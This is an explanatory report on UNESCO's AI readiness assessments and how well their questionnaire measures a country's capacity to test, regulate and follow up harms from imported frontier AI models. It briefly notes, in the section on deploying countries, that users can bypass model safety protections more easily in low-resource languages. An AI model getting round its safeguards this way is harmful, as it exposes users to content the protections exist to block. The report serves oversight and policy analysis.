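# What UNESCO readiness assessments reveal about national capacity to oversee AI

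## What UNESCO's readiness assessments are and how they are made

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, helps governments find out how prepared they are to govern artificial intelligence (AI). In a readiness assessment, a team inside the country answers a long questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), with UNESCO's support. The published country report describes the country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure and makes recommendations to its government. Chile finished the first assessment in 2023, and by November 2025 more than seventy countries had begun one.

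The reports cover topics from broadband speeds to the teaching of AI ethics. Some of this material is relevant to whether a country can oversee the AI systems people use there, including the powerful ones that foreign companies build and run. That depends on who has the skill to examine such systems, which public bodies can enforce rules on their makers, and how the authorities would learn of problems.

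### The Recommendation

The assessments grew out of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), hereafter the Recommendation, which all 193 states that were then members adopted on 23 November 2021. By June 2025 the number stood at 194, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says* (2025). The Recommendation sets out values, principles and eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender and the environment.

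The Recommendation is not binding. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures suit their constitutions, and it contains no penalty for a state that does nothing. It says AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, yet *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (Inter Press Service, 2021) pointed out that some of the states that adopted it were known to use AI for mass surveillance.

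In paragraph 49 of the text, UNESCO recognises that states will start from different places and undertakes to "develop a readiness assessment methodology to assist interested Member States" in finding out where they stand. The word "interested" means that the assessment is voluntary, like the standard it is based on. The same paragraph provides for a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines AI systems rather than countries.

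UNESCO's staff drafted the methodology, and more than twenty outside experts revised it. The experts worked in five sub-groups, one for each dimension of the questionnaire: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and published the questionnaire in 2023.

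### From request to report

An annex to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out example steps that the agency's field offices can adapt to the country and the budget.

A country enters the programme when its government asks, or when UNESCO's headquarters and field offices jointly choose it. UNESCO then seeks high-level political support, so that assessors have access to the relevant ministries, and at the same time sets up a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally the team includes a UNESCO specialist from the regional office, someone from the country's national commission for UNESCO, a contact from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, officials from other ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and business. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles its answers. Where money is short, one consultant may serve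 several countries.

A national launch event comes next. Senior politicians show their support, UNESCO trains the team, and the team agrees a work plan. The team then answers the questionnaire, which mixes open questions about laws and policies with statistics. Many of the statistics come from public databases. If a database leaves the country out, the team may use local figures even if they are not fully comparable. UNESCO does not expect the team to answer every question, but it does expect enough answers to cover each category.

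Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to see what is missing, and may go back to its senior political contacts for data that has been hard to get. Towards the end, it presents a draft report to a wider audience at a second workshop. The final report includes a roadmap that names the institutions the country should build or strengthen. UNESCO designs the roadmap in consultation with the country. It circulates the report nationally and puts it on its online observatory. A government can later ask for a reassessment to track its progress.

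Chile's assessment followed this outline fairly closely. UNESCO contracted Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm, and the work took less than a year, according to indicelatam.cl's *RAM Methodology*. An interministerial committee, formed in August 2023, represented the state. More than 200 people attended workshops in six regions, and more than 100 joined online sessions. Participants imagined the country in 2050 and worked backwards to what the government should do now. Those in the north discussed mining, while those in the south discussed AI's effects on the environment. Ministries reviewed the roadmap, and Foresight's staff drafted the country report, according to the acknowledgements in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023).

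Other countries have arranged the authorship differently. In India the implementing partner was a law firm, Ikigai Law, and the consultations reached more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. In Indonesia a national expert team supported the work. In Ukraine UNESCO gave the project to a consultancy, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. In Namibia a state body, the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology, produced the report with UNESCO, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The "independent consultant" described in the methodology can therefore be a private firm, a panel of national experts or a body of the state being assessed.

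### Who pays, and what the government does

UNESCO (2025) told a United Nations commission on science and technology that three outside funders pay for much of the programme. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, first paid for a pilot in four countries, which were Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, according to UNESCO's notice of the Chilean launch. It then paid for five more countries, and its third grant covers another six and a synthesis of the completed assessments. Japan's government financed six pilots, then twelve further countries and then six others, with a focus on Africa and small island states. The European Commission's department for international partnerships supports work in eighteen countries. If these lists do not overlap, they cover 57 countries.

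When these funders pay, the government being assessed does not have to, and in Chile it did not hire the author either. Governments do take part in nearly every other step. Their political support gives the team access to ministries, their officials sit on the team and provide much of the information, and they help shape the roadmap and often launch the report. Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, unveiled his country's report, as Benamara reported in *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). In Kenya, the education secretary launched the report at a regional forum in Nairobi, which Kenya's delegation to UNESCO describes in *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*.

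### The reports so far

The number of participating countries has grown steadily. UNESCO cited more than fifty when it published the methodology in 2023, according to ITEdgeNews's *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. The figure was more than sixty by October 2024, according to a UNESCO (2024) release on Indonesia, and more than seventy by November 2025. Kazakhstan joined in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

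Far fewer have finished. UNESCO or a government has published, launched or quoted from at least sixteen reports, twelve of which are in the table below. The other four are for the Maldives, Jamaica, Laos and El Salvador. Plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* covers the Maldives report, and the Office of the Prime Minister of Jamaica's *UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report for Jamaica* marks the handover of Jamaica's. UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of the Laos report for January 2026. The true total is probably higher, since UNESCO expected reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba soon after Chile's.

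A report may also be launched before it is published. Egypt's was "not yet public" when the minister presented it, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. Indonesia completed its assessment in October 2024 and sent the report to invited reviewers, and UNESCO released it the following February, the week of the Paris AI summit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia* (2025). Bangladesh's government posted a draft dated April 2025, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) posted the report on its site in November as *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

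| Country | Date | Author or lead | Government partner | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2023 | Foresight, for UNESCO | Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation | McGovern Foundation |
| Kenya | June 2024 | — | Education secretary (at the launch) | — |
| Indonesia | Completed October 2024, released February 2025 | UNESCO, with a national expert team | Ministry of Communications and Informatics | — |
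| Cambodia | 2025 | — | — | — |
| Namibia | August 2025 | National Commission on Research, Science and Technology, with UNESCO | Ministry of Education, Innovation, Youth, Sports, Arts and Culture | Japan |
| Egypt | September 2025 | With UNESCO's regional office | Ministry of Communications and Information Technology | European Union |
| Bangladesh | Draft April 2025, report November 2025 | UNESCO | ICT Division (posted the draft) | — |
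| South Africa | By November 2025 | — | — | — |
| Senegal | By November 2025 | — | — | McGovern Foundation |
| India | February 2026 | UNESCO, with Ikigai Law | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology; IndiaAI Mission | McGovern Foundation |
| Philippines | — | — | — | — |
| Guatemala | — | — | — | — |

A dash means that the table does not give that detail. The country may still have had an author, partner or funder. For South Africa and Senegal, the date is the month UNESCO quoted findings from their assessments to the United Nations commission.

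### What a report of this kind can show

A team that works inside a country with its ministries' cooperation can learn things that are hard to see from abroad. In Chile, the team found that ministries used to combining databases for welfare programmes had guidelines ready for AI, while others were only starting to explore it. The reports also identify gaps. In the foreword to Chile's report, which the government cooperated in publishing, UNESCO's assistant director-general, Gabriela Ramos, wrote that the country did not yet have rules for government purchases of AI systems or ways for people harmed by such systems to seek redress.

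Still, the government is a partner in the work, which affects the evidence. Foresight Consulting (2024), which carried out Chile's assessment, reports that officials shared little when consultants approached them one at a time. When asked as a group about their work on AI, with no suggestion of an evaluation, they all became eager to contribute. The consultants headed this lesson with the remark that policymakers like to share how they use AI "(even if they are not!)". The firm also notes that people who come to public workshops select themselves and may not represent the country.

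It therefore seems reasonable to trust a report more when it records a gap than when it records a strength. Officials have some reason to overstate what their ministry does and less reason to invent a missing power. However, UNESCO uses the findings to decide what help to offer, so reporting a gap can also be a way to request support. But anyone can check a missing law against the statute book, while a claim that a regulator is "active" or "coordinating" is much harder to test from outside.

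Some reports seem more favorable than others. El Salvador's report, which UNESCO prepared with the national AI agency, credits the country's legal framework with strengthening its position in regional readiness indicators, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. That may well be true, but the agency had an interest in that conclusion.

Countries volunteer for the assessments, which skews the sample in a way that is hard to correct. Foresight Consulting observes that governments may resist an assessment when they expect to do badly, and in Chile the resistance gave way because the science ministry wanted material for a new national AI policy. The countries that finish probably have at least one ministry that cares about AI. If oversight is weak even there, it is unlikely to be stronger in similar countries that never volunteered. This inference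 does not apply to every country outside the programme, since a rich country with strong regulators might see no need for UNESCO's help.

UNDP's AI Landscape Assessments do not remove the problem, because UNDP also undertook them in response to government demand. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these assessments, and ten more are under way. Where the two agencies' findings agree, the reason may be that they assessed similar kinds of countries.

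UNESCO says it does not intend to rank countries, and the reports would not support a ranking because different authors wrote them, using different mixes of local and international data, and each team could leave questions unanswered. If a report does not mention, for example, a procedure for reporting AI failures, the country may have no such procedure, or the author may not have looked for one. Readers can conclude that the country lacks the procedure only if the report says so.

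Country reports can also go out of date quickly. On 2 May 2024, Chile published a new AI policy and introduced an AI bill, both following the recommendations in its UNESCO report (UNESCO, 2024). This is good evidence that an assessment can influence a government, but it also meant that the report's account of Chilean policy was outdated within about a year. The Chilean consultants complained that institutions adapt their rules more slowly than AI advances. Natalia González, who coordinates UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, expects periodic reviews for this reason. Until a review takes place, a country report is best read as a description of the country at the time of the assessment.

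### Frontier models, deploying countries and oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies make such models, and the wider AI industry is concentrated too. In her foreword to Chile's report, Ramos wrote that two countries, the United States and China, and about a dozen companies account for a major share of the industry. A deploying country is one where a model is used but was not developed. For any given frontier model, that describes almost every country.

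Such a country has its own reasons to examine the AI systems it imports. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes work by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, reports that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data than in English. The panel also finds that a country can have AI capacity without developing frontier models. For instance, it can build test sets with native speakers and use them to check how a system performs.

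The oversight relevant to the country reports consists of four tasks: learning what an AI system does, testing it, compelling changes to it, and following up on harm. UNESCO's Recommendation provides a basis for each task, though it does not divide the work this way.

An overseer needs to know what a system is for, what data went into it, what safeguards it has and where it is in use. The developer or the organisation using the system usually holds this information. Under paragraph 51, states should set up enforceable transparency protocols that cover privately held information of public interest. Paragraph 38 extends transparency efforts to systems "with extra-territorial impact", which is relevant to countries that deploy systems developed abroad. Paragraph 43 covers protection for whistle-blowers, which matters because some facts will only come from inside a company.

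Testing checks what the developer has claimed. Model evaluation means structured testing of a model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour, ranging from a few hundred questions in a local language to months of work by specialists. Some governments have an AI safety institute, meaning any public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In the Recommendation, UNESCO gives much of the testing to those who build and run AI systems, who should test risky ones broadly before release. States are involved through external review (paragraph 53) and through standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" (paragraph 64). But a state cannot review a company's tests unless it employs or can call on people who understand them.

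Compelling changes takes legal authority. A regulator is a public body with such authority over some use of AI, often a data protection or telecoms authority whose mandate predates the technology. It can act only as far as its enforcement powers allow, meaning its legal powers to demand information, inspect, fine, restrict or suspend. Paragraph 55 calls for "strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions". Paragraph 62 lists the kinds of body, including independent data protection authorities, that should monitor AI which states buy for sensitive uses such as policing, welfare and health care. Frontier models are harder to regulate because the company may have no office, staff or assets in the country.

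Incident reporting is a procedure for reporting harms or failures of AI systems to a public body that records and acts on them. A report is followed by an investigation, a remedy for the person harmed and, ideally, a correction that prevents the next case. Under paragraph 55, states should make sure that harms are "investigated and redressed". Paragraph 54 includes the possibility of redress across borders, which a deploying country would need when the injured person is in that country and the company is abroad.

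## What the questionnaire asks about oversight and what it leaves out

The Readiness Assessment Methodology touches on all four of these tasks, but unevenly. Its questions cover written laws and policies in the most detail, and say much less about whether a public body could examine an AI system or make a company change one. Country reports tend to have the same gaps because their writers work from the questionnaire. The first section of UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), for example, is based on it, according to the report's catalogue entry.

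### Five dimensions and no score

The form opens with five general questions. UNESCO asks whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation, which sectors it has picked out for intervention, whether it tells people when public services use AI to profile them or make decisions about them, which ministries are responsible for AI, and what the main obstacles to regulation are.

The remaining questions fall into the five dimensions. The legal dimension is the most relevant to oversight and covers AI policy, data protection, data sharing, government purchasing, freedom of information, due process, online speech and the digital skills of public servants. The social and cultural dimension covers public trust, gaps in internet use, the environment, health and culture. The scientific and educational dimension covers research and teaching, and the economic dimension covers jobs, spending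 on AI services and the size of the technology sector. The technical dimension ranges from electricity and broadband to data centres, standards and the quality of official statistics.

In most of the qualitative questions, UNESCO asks whether the country has a certain law or policy, where to find the text, and, if there is none, whether one is being developed. Sub-questions then cover its contents. The most frequent sub-question, which appears 23 times, is whether anyone has assessed how effective the law or policy is. Quantitative questions call for figures, such as average download speed or AI patents per person. In the technical dimension, UNESCO fills in many of these figures itself from existing databases and lets the country update them.

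The mix of descriptive and quantitative questions varies by dimension. Readers learn about a country's laws from an author's description, because the legal dimension has only two quantitative questions, which ask for the country's scores on a cybersecurity index and an open data index. The questions on skills and infrastructure ask mostly for figures, so the information on expertise consists mainly of counts. The questionnaire gives no points or total score, in keeping with UNESCO's aim not to rank countries.

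The questionnaire covers AI strategies in far more detail than binding law. It has one sub-question about binding AI regulation (2.2.1.2), on efficacy, compared with ten about a national AI strategy, including whether a diverse team wrote it, whether it mentions human rights and whether it has a budget. A country with a new AI law could complete this part of the questionnaire without saying who enforces the law, against whom, or with what penalties.

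The table lists the questions closest to each oversight task.

| Oversight task | Closest questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a system does | 1.3, 2.2.5.1.2, 2.2.6.1.2, 2.2.6.2.2 | Notice to the public about AI in public services; individuals' requests for information; duties to tell people they are dealing with AI; requests by regulators or courts |
| Testing it | 2.2.1.1.9, 2.2.4.1.2 to 2.2.4.1.6, 6.2.2.1 | Impact assessments that the AI strategy requires; approval and vendor certification in government purchasing; participation in standard-setting |
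| Compelling changes | 2.2.1.2, 2.2.2.2.8, 2.2.7.1 | Binding AI rules; enforcement of data protection law; removal of unlawful online content |
| Following up harm | 2.2.2.2.8, 2.2.6.2 | Compensation for data protection violations; monitoring, redress and remedy for harm from AI |

### Expertise

In the introduction to the methodology, UNESCO defines capacity as including "the ability to assess AI systems in line with the Recommendation". The questionnaire has no direct question about whether anyone in government has that ability.

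The category that sounds closest to oversight capacity, "public sector capacity" (2.2.8), has one main question, on whether the government has a strategy or programme to improve digital skills in the public sector. Its two sub-questions cover whether a digital skills programme exists and whether new public employees must take it. It is the only category in the legal dimension without a sub-question on efficacy. A digital skills programme may be very useful, for instance by teaching staff to handle applications online, but checking a developer's claims about a chatbot takes other skills, such as writing test questions, judging whether there are enough of them to support a conclusion, and noticing when the developer tested an older version than the one on sale.

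Elsewhere, the questionnaire covers technical talent almost entirely through counts. The scientific dimension asks for the per capita numbers of AI researchers in universities and public research organisations, AI publications and citations, patents, AI-related doctorates, commits (saved changes to code) in AI projects on the software platform GitHub, and "Kaggle grandmasters", people who hold the top rank on the data science competition website Kaggle. The economic dimension asks for the share of job advertisements that require AI skills, the share of employees who work as data scientists, and the concentration of people with AI skills among a country's LinkedIn members.

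These figures describe a country's pool of talent, but oversight also depends on where those people work. A country whose programmers mostly work remotely for foreign firms could have many GitHub commits but no engineers at its data protection authority. Per capita figures also don't show how many people there are, which matters more for staffing a small specialist team. Suppose a country of 200 million people has 100 Kaggle grandmasters and a country of 2 million has one. Both have 0.5 per million, but only the larger country could staff a testing team from them.

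The counts are still somewhat useful, especially when low. In the Recommendation, UNESCO calls on states to work with researchers when investigating malicious uses of AI, and a university can help a regulator only if it has people who know the subject. A country with almost no AI researchers would probably have to look abroad for help. A high count is less informative because those researchers may never work with a regulator.

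Question 1.4 asks which ministries are responsible for AI governance and invites the author to describe "the composition of the teams". A careful author could use it to report that a ministry's AI unit has, say, four lawyers and one engineer. But the question concerns ministries, and data protection and telecoms authorities are often separate from them. Question 2.2.2.2.11 asks only whether a data protection body exists and what its mandate is.

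### Enforcement

The form is more direct about legal powers. Question 2.2.2.2.8 asks whether the data protection law includes enforcement mechanisms and compensation for violations. Question 2.2.6.2 asks whether a law or policy provides for monitoring, redress and remedies when AI systems cause harm. If so, question 2.2.6.2.2 asks whether it allows regulators or courts to request information about AI systems "and their inner workings". This is the question in the form closest to the everyday work of an AI regulator.

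Question 2.2.6.2.2 applies only to the law or policy that the author has named under 2.2.6.2. Many countries have no law on harm from AI, so their authors may well skip the question. A data protection authority, consumer agency or bank supervisor in such a country might still be able to demand documents from an AI company under its own statute, but the form has no obvious place to record those powers. A country that relies on its existing regulators could therefore look weaker on paper than one with a new AI law that nobody has used.

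A power to request information may not be enough to obtain it. The question also does not cover what happens when a company refuses, or whether the law applies to a company with no presence in the country.

UNESCO does not ask how much money regulators have, how many people they employ or how often they have used their powers. It does ask about the budget for the national AI strategy (question 2.2.1.1.8) and public funding for AI research (question 4.2.1.1.4), but a government could answer both in full without reporting what it spends on supervising AI. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) include regulators' resources when they score governments' published AI policies in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They assess whether the responsible body has staff, expertise and stable funding separately from whether the rule is enforceable. They point out that a statute can set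 detailed duties while the institution in charge lacks the staff or authority to carry them out.

The sub-questions on efficacy might reveal past enforcement. UNESCO asks for a link to any evaluation of the data protection law, and a good evaluation would probably count investigations and fines. But if a country reports that nobody has evaluated its law, the regulator may still be enforcing it regularly.

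The questionnaire also gives limited coverage to competition and online safety regulators. UNESCO's introduction to the legal dimension mentions "preventing abuse of dominant market positions", which matters in an industry with so few large companies, but none of the questions that follow deals with competition authorities. The questions on online safety (2.2.7) cover the removal of hate speech and disinformation and the duties of online intermediaries, but they don't specify whether a company that runs a chatbot counts as an intermediary.

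The questionnaire covers government purchasing better. Under 2.2.4, UNESCO asks whether officials need special approval to buy AI systems and whether the state keeps a list of certified vendors. It also asks whether certification is mandatory and whether it covers ethics as well as technical quality. A government can use a contract to obtain information and changes that it has no legal power to demand, but it has no such leverage over a chatbot that the public uses directly. UNESCO also does not ask whether officials try out a product before they buy it.

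### Incidents and frontier models

No question covers incident reporting. The closest is 2.2.6.2, which mentions "monitoring", and an author whose country had a reporting procedure might describe it there. But that question is mainly about redress, which usually starts when an injured person complains. Incident reporting can also catch failures that the people affected never notice, or that only the developer can see.

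The form does not cover model evaluation either. Question 2.2.1.1.9 asks whether the AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain domains, but such an assessment may include tests or consist entirely of paperwork. UNESCO leaves the examination of individual systems to the Ethical Impact Assessment, which it presents at the concluding workshop for the national team to discuss adopting. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves out whether anyone in the country could carry out the tests.

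General-purpose models do not appear in the questionnaire. UNESCO launched the tool less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its experts did most of their work before such systems were in wide use. The nearest question is 5.2.2.1.1, on whether the AI services that companies buy "tend to be domestically produced or imported". A country can answer it in one word, and it does not cover what ministries buy, what people use for free at home, or which models the services use.

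The question above it, 5.2.2.1, may also produce unreliable figures, because two careful teams could report on different industries. It concerns spending on AI services by the industry coded SIC 62, which a footnote describes as securities and commodities brokers, but question 5.2.3.2 uses code 62.0 for computer programming.

Incident reporting is not hard to ask about. The worksheet for a government self-assessment from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, includes a question on whether a country has any national requirements or frameworks for reporting or responding to AI incidents or harms (OECD, 2026). Other questions cover funded training to build technical and regulatory capacity among public servants, safeguards for AI agents that act with more autonomy, and coordination between the regulators of private-sector AI. But even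 this newer form has no question on how many technical specialists a regulator employs or whether the government can test a model.

### An invented country with perfect answers

Arland, an invented country, gives the best possible answer to every question that bears on oversight. It has a binding AI law, and its AI strategy has a budget and requires impact assessments before anyone uses AI in health care or policing. Its data protection law provides for fines and compensation, and a data protection authority has a mandate to enforce it. Another law gives people a remedy when AI harms them and lets regulators and courts request information about a system's inner workings. Officials need special approval to buy AI, and new civil servants must take a digital skills course. Arland has many AI researchers, patents and Kaggle grandmasters per person. Its companies import most of their AI services.

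People in Arland use a foreign company's chatbot. When it answers in the national language, it sometimes recommends twice the safe dose of a common heart drug, and a pharmacist notices. The completed form does not show where the pharmacist should report this, or whether anyone would connect the report with a similar one from another town.

Suppose the pharmacist writes to the data protection authority anyway. To find out how often the chatbot makes the mistake, someone there has to ask it several hundred questions about medicines in the national language, have a doctor check the answers, and repeat the test when the company updates the model. The form records that new civil servants take a digital skills course and that the universities have AI researchers, but not whether the authority employs anyone who could run such a test or has the money to pay a university to do it.

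Next, the authority asks the company what safety tests it ran in the national language. The company has no office in Arland and does not answer. The form shows that regulators are allowed to ask, but not whether they can penalise a foreign company for ignoring them or whether any foreign company has ever replied.

Two very different countries could give Arland's answers to all the questions above. In one, the authority employs thirty engineers, keeps a register of AI incidents and last year fined a foreign company that ignored its questions. In the other, the authority consists of a director and two lawyers who have never opened a case about AI. A reader might be able to tell them apart if someone had evaluated the laws and the report linked to the evaluation, or if the author had chosen to describe the authority's staff, but the questionnaire doesn't require either.

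### "Absent" and "not asked"

A country report may omit incident reporting, for example, partly because UNESCO's questionnaire does not ask about it. The author therefore has no particular reason to bring it up, whether or not the country has a procedure. If the questionnaire did ask, an answer that the country had no procedure would be good evidence that none existed.

A reader may learn little about whether a country has a procedure for reporting AI incidents from a report that doesn't mention the subject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 countries have such a procedure. With no question to prompt them, authors mention the procedure in 6 of those 30 reports and note the lack of one in 7 of the other 70. Of the 87 reports that don't mention the subject, 24, or 28%, are for countries that have a procedure. Reading one of these reports would therefore lower the reader's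 estimate only from 30% to 28%.

If a report doesn't mention something, that is some evidence that the country lacks it, especially if it is something a government would be proud of. The consultants in Chile found officials eager to talk about their work on AI, and a ministry with a working incident register would probably want it in the report. If authors mentioned the procedure in 24 of the 30 reports instead of 6, only 6 of the 69 remaining countries, or 9%, would have one. The evidence is weaker for things an author might not think to look for, such as an engineer in a telecoms authority or a power in a consumer protection statute.

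Prabhakar and colleagues note that an unsuccessful search does not always mean that a provision is absent, since governments publish in different languages and in different amounts of detail. Counting every failed search as a gap would penalise countries whose documents are hard to find, so they mark such items as "not-scorable" and state how much of the scheme they could score. The OECD worksheet has separate boxes for "planned", "in progress" and "implemented", but a single box for "No" and "Don't know", so a country that has checked and found nothing gives the same answer as one that has not checked.

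A report that mentions a topic is more informative than one that doesn't. If a report discusses incident reporting although no question covers it, someone involved in the assessment thought it important.

### A tool for ethical governance in general

UNESCO could fairly reply that it did not build the form to measure oversight of powerful models. The Recommendation is much broader than that, and the form has to suit countries without reliable electricity as well as those with their own AI industries. A detailed audit of every regulator would also make a long questionnaire much longer. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly describe UNESCO's assessments as a tool for national diagnosis and policy dialogue, which serves a different purpose from a score based on the text of a country's policies.

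In its guidance, UNESCO also encourages teams to add details that it has "not explicitly requested" if these would shed light on a strength or a problem. For example, the form includes questions about budgets and monitoring for the AI strategy, and UNESCO says teams should consider these topics elsewhere too. It also asks them to describe the obstacles to effective regulation in each dimension. A team that followed this advice could fill most of the gaps described above.

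Stakeholders can also raise subjects that are not on the form. The form's questions on culture concern the use of AI to preserve heritage and minority languages. In Chile, according to Foresight Consulting, stakeholders also raised the effect of generative AI on culture and the creative industries. The discussion led to a recommendation that a working group report on the subject.

This reply works well against the charge that UNESCO made a poor tool, but less well as a reason to rely on country reports for evidence about oversight, because what a team adds depends on who its members are and what they think of. If one report describes a regulator's engineers and another does not, the difference may come from the teams that wrote them. UNESCO's introduction to the legal dimension includes "the capacity to implement and enforce the regulatory frameworks" in what the dimension covers, but hardly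 any of the questions that follow deal with that capacity.

### Has UNESCO revised the form?

UNESCO does not appear to have published a revised questionnaire by December 2026. In its November 2025 statement to the United Nations commission, it listed "refining the methodology" among the activities under its third grant from the McGovern Foundation, but did not say what would change. Foresight Consulting had reported that the Chilean assessment produced feedback and identified areas for improvement when the tool is used in the Southern Hemisphere.

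The closest thing to a new version of the questionnaire is the G20's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), which UNESCO staff co-wrote and which came out of Brazil's G20 presidency. It adapts the questionnaire and divides it into six dimensions, one of them devoted to national policies and strategies. G20 members and guest countries answered it. The toolkit's stated addition is an "expanded inclusiveness component", which gathers more data on how technology and skilled people are distributed.

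The toolkit also defines capacity more narrowly. UNESCO's definition begins with the ability to assess AI systems. The G20 version leaves this out and defines capacity as the ability to assess whether a country has the relevant people, infrastructure, policies and regulations. In this respect, the adaptation is further from oversight than the original.

UNESCO's own assessments have kept the original structure. India's report, released in February 2026, covers the same five dimensions as the 2023 form, according to *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness* in Outlook Business. UNESCO could add questions on incidents or regulators' staff without changing the dimensions, but these would help only countries that start or repeat an assessment after UNESCO publishes them.

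## Technical expertise in the country reports

Arland's regulator needed someone who could write several hundred test questions, run them and judge the answers. That person might work for the regulator, teach at a university or write software for a bank. In country reports, "skills" and "talent" often refer to all of these people, and sometimes to the whole population. For oversight, it matters whether a finding describes the public's digital skills, the country's AI researchers and engineers, or the knowledge of people inside ministries and regulators. The published findings are thinnest on ministries and regulators, the bodies that would oversee AI.

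The findings on the twelve countries come from UNESCO's summaries of its reports, government descriptions of them, and accounts by journalists and researchers. These sources give the main results of long documents, so a topic they leave out may still appear in the full report. They contain nothing about expertise in the Philippines or Guatemala, and very little about expertise in Senegal and Egypt.

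### Digital skills in the population

In South Africa, 15% of people had basic skills in information and communication technology and 5% had advanced skills, compared with global averages of roughly 44% and 7.5%. UNESCO gave these figures to the United Nations commission in November 2025 without giving the year of the underlying survey. International surveys usually count tasks such as copying a file or attaching a document to an email as basic skills, and writing a computer program as an advanced skill.

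South Africa has about a third of the usual share of people with basic skills, but two-thirds of the usual share with advanced skills. In a country of more than 60 million people, the 5% with advanced skills are still about 3 million, and a regulator's testing team might need ten or twenty of them. If South African regulators lack engineers, the low percentage is probably not the main reason.

The public's skills also matter to oversight, because people who know that a chatbot can be wrong are more likely to check its answers and complain about the bad ones. Some of the most useful knowledge isn't technical. UNESCO describes agricultural AI tools in Senegal that were trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas and worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. A farmer who speaks Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language, might notice these problems sooner than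 an engineer in Dakar, but somebody would still have to collect such observations and test whether they hold generally.

Governments mostly respond with mass training and changes to schooling. South Africa has a digital skills programme for 500,000 participants (Chiwewe and Marivate, 2025, *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*), less than 1% of its population. Kenya plans to add AI to curricula at all levels, and Namibia's research commission is running projects to bring coding and AI into schools. Weak infrastructure slows such efforts. UNESCO reports that 17% of Kenya's rural population has internet access, compared with 44% in urban areas, and that only 65.4% of Namibian schools had a connection in 2023.

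People use the word "talent" loosely when estimating Indonesia's needs. According to its UNESCO report, the country needs 9 million more technology workers by 2030, a figure repeated in The Jakarta Post's *RI struggles with regulatory, infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025). Two weeks earlier, The Jakarta Post's *As users surge, Indonesia falls short on AI talent* (2025) had put the need at a pool of about 12 million people. The two figures would agree if Indonesia already had around 3 million. But participants in a Jakarta roundtable, described by AI Singapore (2026), used a projected gap of only 2.5 million AI and digital professionals.

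The estimates may cover different jobs, but they are forecasts of what a growing digital economy will need, and most of the workers would build websites, run networks or sell software. Indonesia could fill all 9 million posts without adding anyone who tests AI models for the government. It could also set up a competent testing team long before the gap closes.

### Researchers and engineers

Research spending is one of the few measures the accounts give for more than one country. Indonesia spends about 0.2% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research, against a global average of around 2%, according to The Jakarta Post. UNESCO says this limits the country's capacity for research on ethical AI. Chile's public spending on research was 0.34% of GDP in 2020, according to UNESCO's notice of the launch there. Cambodia's spending is also low, according to *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM)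 Report 2025* (2026), a summary its national contact point posted on an OECD database.

These percentages cover all research, including medicine and agriculture, so they are only a rough guide to AI. Chile's concentration of AI talent has grown every year since 2017 despite the low spending, but it is more than twice as high among men as among women.

India, at the other end of the range, has 16% of the world's AI talent, and applicants there have filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010, according to UNESCO (2026). India's Press Information Bureau puts annual growth in AI hiring at about 33%. The government supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI research and training.

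The Namibia University of Science and Technology recently began offering the country's first bachelor's degree devoted to AI, with money from the central bank, according to Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026) in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*. All three work for the commission that produced Namibia's country report, and they present the degree as a response to the "critical shortage of AI expertise" that the assessment identified. Cambodia has new master's programmes in AI and data science and a growing number of AI publications, but its summary still describes the demand for advanced talent as critical.

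The number of degrees is a poor measure of what students learn. For *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (2026), Sultana, Samad and colleagues examined 35 computing programmes and interviewed 59 people. They found outdated curricula, few chances for lecturers to update their own knowledge, too little computing power and almost no teaching of AI ethics. The lack of ethics teaching matters for oversight because graduates who have only learned to build models may never have practised looking for ways a model could harm people.

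The study by Sultana and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on AI expertise in Bangladesh among the sources here. Its subtitle refers to perspectives from "the Academia, Industry, and Government", but they interviewed 25 students, nine lecturers and 25 people from industry, and no officials. They chose interviewees for their knowledge, so the results may not describe Bangladeshi computing in general.

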